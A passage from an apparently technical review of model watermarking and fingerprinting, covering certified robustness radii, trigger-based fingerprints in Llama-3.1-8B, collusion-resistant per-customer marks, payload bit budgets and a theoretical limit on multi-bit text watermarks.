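More noise makes the pictures slightly worse, and beyond a certain point it also shrinks the radius, because the mark becomes harder to learn.

The certified changes are very small. The average noise level is 0.01, so a radius of 1.48 allows a total distance of about 0.015. Spread evenly over the roughly 860 million weights of the main network, this is about 0.0000005 per weight, which is less than a single step of fine-tuning typically changes them. The certificate doesn't cover fine-tuning, but the mark survived it in experiments. After 2,000 steps on each of four sets of images, the verifier still recognised at least 99.1% of cases at a false positive rate of one in a million.

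Distance is also a poor measure of damage. The rescaling described earlier does no harm to the model but can still move it outside the certified region. A student model trained by distillation is outside that region from the start.

The proof has a converse, which Qi and colleagues call tightness. For any change that violates their condition, one can construct a classifier that fits all the measurements but for which verification fails. So nobody can prove a larger radius from those measurements alone, though a larger change may still leave the mark intact.

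The verifier also needs the suspect's weights to add noise. In tests by Qi and colleagues, even the smallest deliberate changes defeated the mark completely without noise, but with noise the detection rate was still 96.5% under the largest changes. The radius doesn't protect innocent developers, because the false positive rate depends on how often unmarked models make the planned mistake. A judge would have to check this on more than one unmarked model.

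### Triggers as a limited supply

A trigger set's practical capacity is the number of triggers that still work. Each public proof uses up the triggers it reveals, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues ask how many triggers a language model can hold (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Earlier schemes used natural questions with random replies, and Llama-3.1-8B began to lose ability after learning about 256 of them. A random reply conflicts with what the model already knows about the question. Questions made of random tokens cause much less harm but are easy to filter out. Nasery and colleagues instead choose a reply that is sensible but uncommon:

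1. A language model writes an ordinary question of 16 tokens.
2. The owner ranks every possible next token by the probability that the unmarked model gives it.
3. The owner sets aside the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability.
4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the prearranged reply.

They added 24,576 triggers to Llama-3.1-8B this way with little loss on standard benchmarks. When they embedded 8,192 triggers and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, more than 60% of the triggers still worked.

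Nasery and colleagues also pull the weights back towards the original model during embedding and mix in ordinary text, to protect the model's other abilities. With 1,024 triggers, the effects were as follows:

| Type of reply | Abilities protected | Benchmark score | Triggers left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
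| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The better replies improve both columns. Protecting the model's abilities then raises benchmark scores by another three points but loses a fifth of the triggers, so the owner still has to choose between fidelity and robustness.

Each of these triggers is weak evidence on its own. The owner picks each reply from three candidates, so an unrelated model that happens to favour one of them matches the owner's choice up to a third of the time. If 60% of triggers survive, an owner needs about 140 per proof. With a threshold of 75 matches, the owner would then identify a copy about 95% of the time and wrongly flag an unrelated model less than once in a million. At 140 triggers per proof, 8,192 triggers are enough for 58 public proofs.

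This calculation uses the worst case, the one-in-three limit. The unmarked Llama model gave the chosen replies an average probability of 1.4%, and if unrelated models matched that rarely, 12 triggers would be enough. But a judge would need evidence from other models to rely on the 1.4% figure. The one-in-three limit doesn't require that evidence because, like other such rates, it is based on a random secret key.

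A large supply of triggers also helps an owner who gives each customer a separately marked copy. Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random 24.3% of all the triggers, so that copies overlap. If no two copies shared a trigger, customers who pooled their copies could compare the answers and avoid any on which they differed. With the overlap, any three copies share about 1.4% of the triggers, or 29 out of 2,048. All three respond to these in the same way, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the shared triggers. In simulations with 2,048 customers, the owner could nearly always identify one of three colluding customers once there were more than 2,048 triggers in total. The number of triggers needed grows slowly with the number of customers but very quickly with the number who collude.

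### One budget for fidelity, capacity and verifiability

An owner has to use the same payload bits to identify the customer, keep false accusations rare and repair errors, while leaving some bits unused for the next dispute. For example, an owner could embed 1,600 bits with Uchida and colleagues' scheme, which Li and colleagues report lowers accuracy by 0.296 points. The owner would divide the payload into separate batches and reveal one batch, with its part of the key, in each public proof. In the first two rows of the table, 6.8% of the bits in a stolen copy are wrong, and in the third 20% are. Each batch is just long enough to recognise the copy about 95% of the time.

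| What one proof must do | Errors in the copy | Errors allowed | Bits per proof | Proofs available | Chance of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm one known payload | 6.8% | 5 | 40 | 40 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Pick out one of a million customers | 6.8% | 9 | 80 | 20 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| Pick out one of a million customers | 20% | 49 | 200 | 8 | 1 in 7 million |

In the 80-bit batch, distinguishing a million customers takes 20 bits, and keeping the false positive rate for the whole search at one in 4.6 million takes another 22. The remaining 38 compensate for errors, compared with about 157 in the 200-bit batch.

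An owner who wants 20 proofs even against the more heavily damaged copy needs 4,000 bits. If the trend in Li and colleagues' results continues, embedding them would lower accuracy by about 0.44 points instead of 0.30. The owner could avoid the extra loss by settling for eight proofs or by not naming the customer. Accepting a higher false positive rate would also shorten each batch.

The budget assumes that errors are independent, that a longer payload is no more fragile per bit, and that revealing one batch doesn't help anyone damage the others. The last assumption is doubtful for this scheme, because all the bits share the same weights. Nagai and colleagues' overwriting tests showed that new bits in a layer can disturb old ones, so the real number of proofs may be lower.

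### A limit for marks in generated text

A theorem in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a similar budget for content watermarks. In its setting, a model hides one of M messages in a sequence it generates, such as a text or a protein, and the verifier has secret side information that helps to decode the message. The theorem relates four quantities: the false positive rate α, the rate at which the verifier misses or misreads the message, the distortion of the model's output, and the amount of information hidden per token.

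If P(x) is the probability that the model generates sequence x, and the mark doesn't distort these probabilities, the lowest possible error rate is

Σ_x max(P(x) − α/M, 0)

The term α/M appears because the M messages share the permitted false positives. Suppose a model chooses among 2⁵⁰ equally likely texts, an owner wants to distinguish a million customers, and the judge allows one false positive in a billion. Each text has a probability just below α/M, so the sum is zero and perfect detection is possible in principle. Distinguishing the customers takes about 20 bits and meeting the false positive limit takes about 30, which uses up the text's 50 bits of randomness. With only 2⁴⁰ texts, even the best scheme would fail 99.9% of the time.

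Predictable answers can therefore carry very little hidden information. If the model gives one particular answer 90% of the time, a strict verifier must fail to detect the mark in about 90% of cases. Letting the mark distort the output lowers the error rate by at most the size of the distortion. A distortion of one percentage point in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, lowers the error rate by at most one point. For long texts from a process with stable statistics, the hidden information per token can't exceed the average randomness per token.

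He and colleagues prove this for marks that a service adds while generating a sequence, provided that neither the text nor the side information alone reveals the message. Their result does not limit the payload that a judge reads from a model's weights, as in Uchida and colleagues' scheme. It also assumes that the verifier receives the text unaltered, so paraphrasing or editing would reduce the capacity further.
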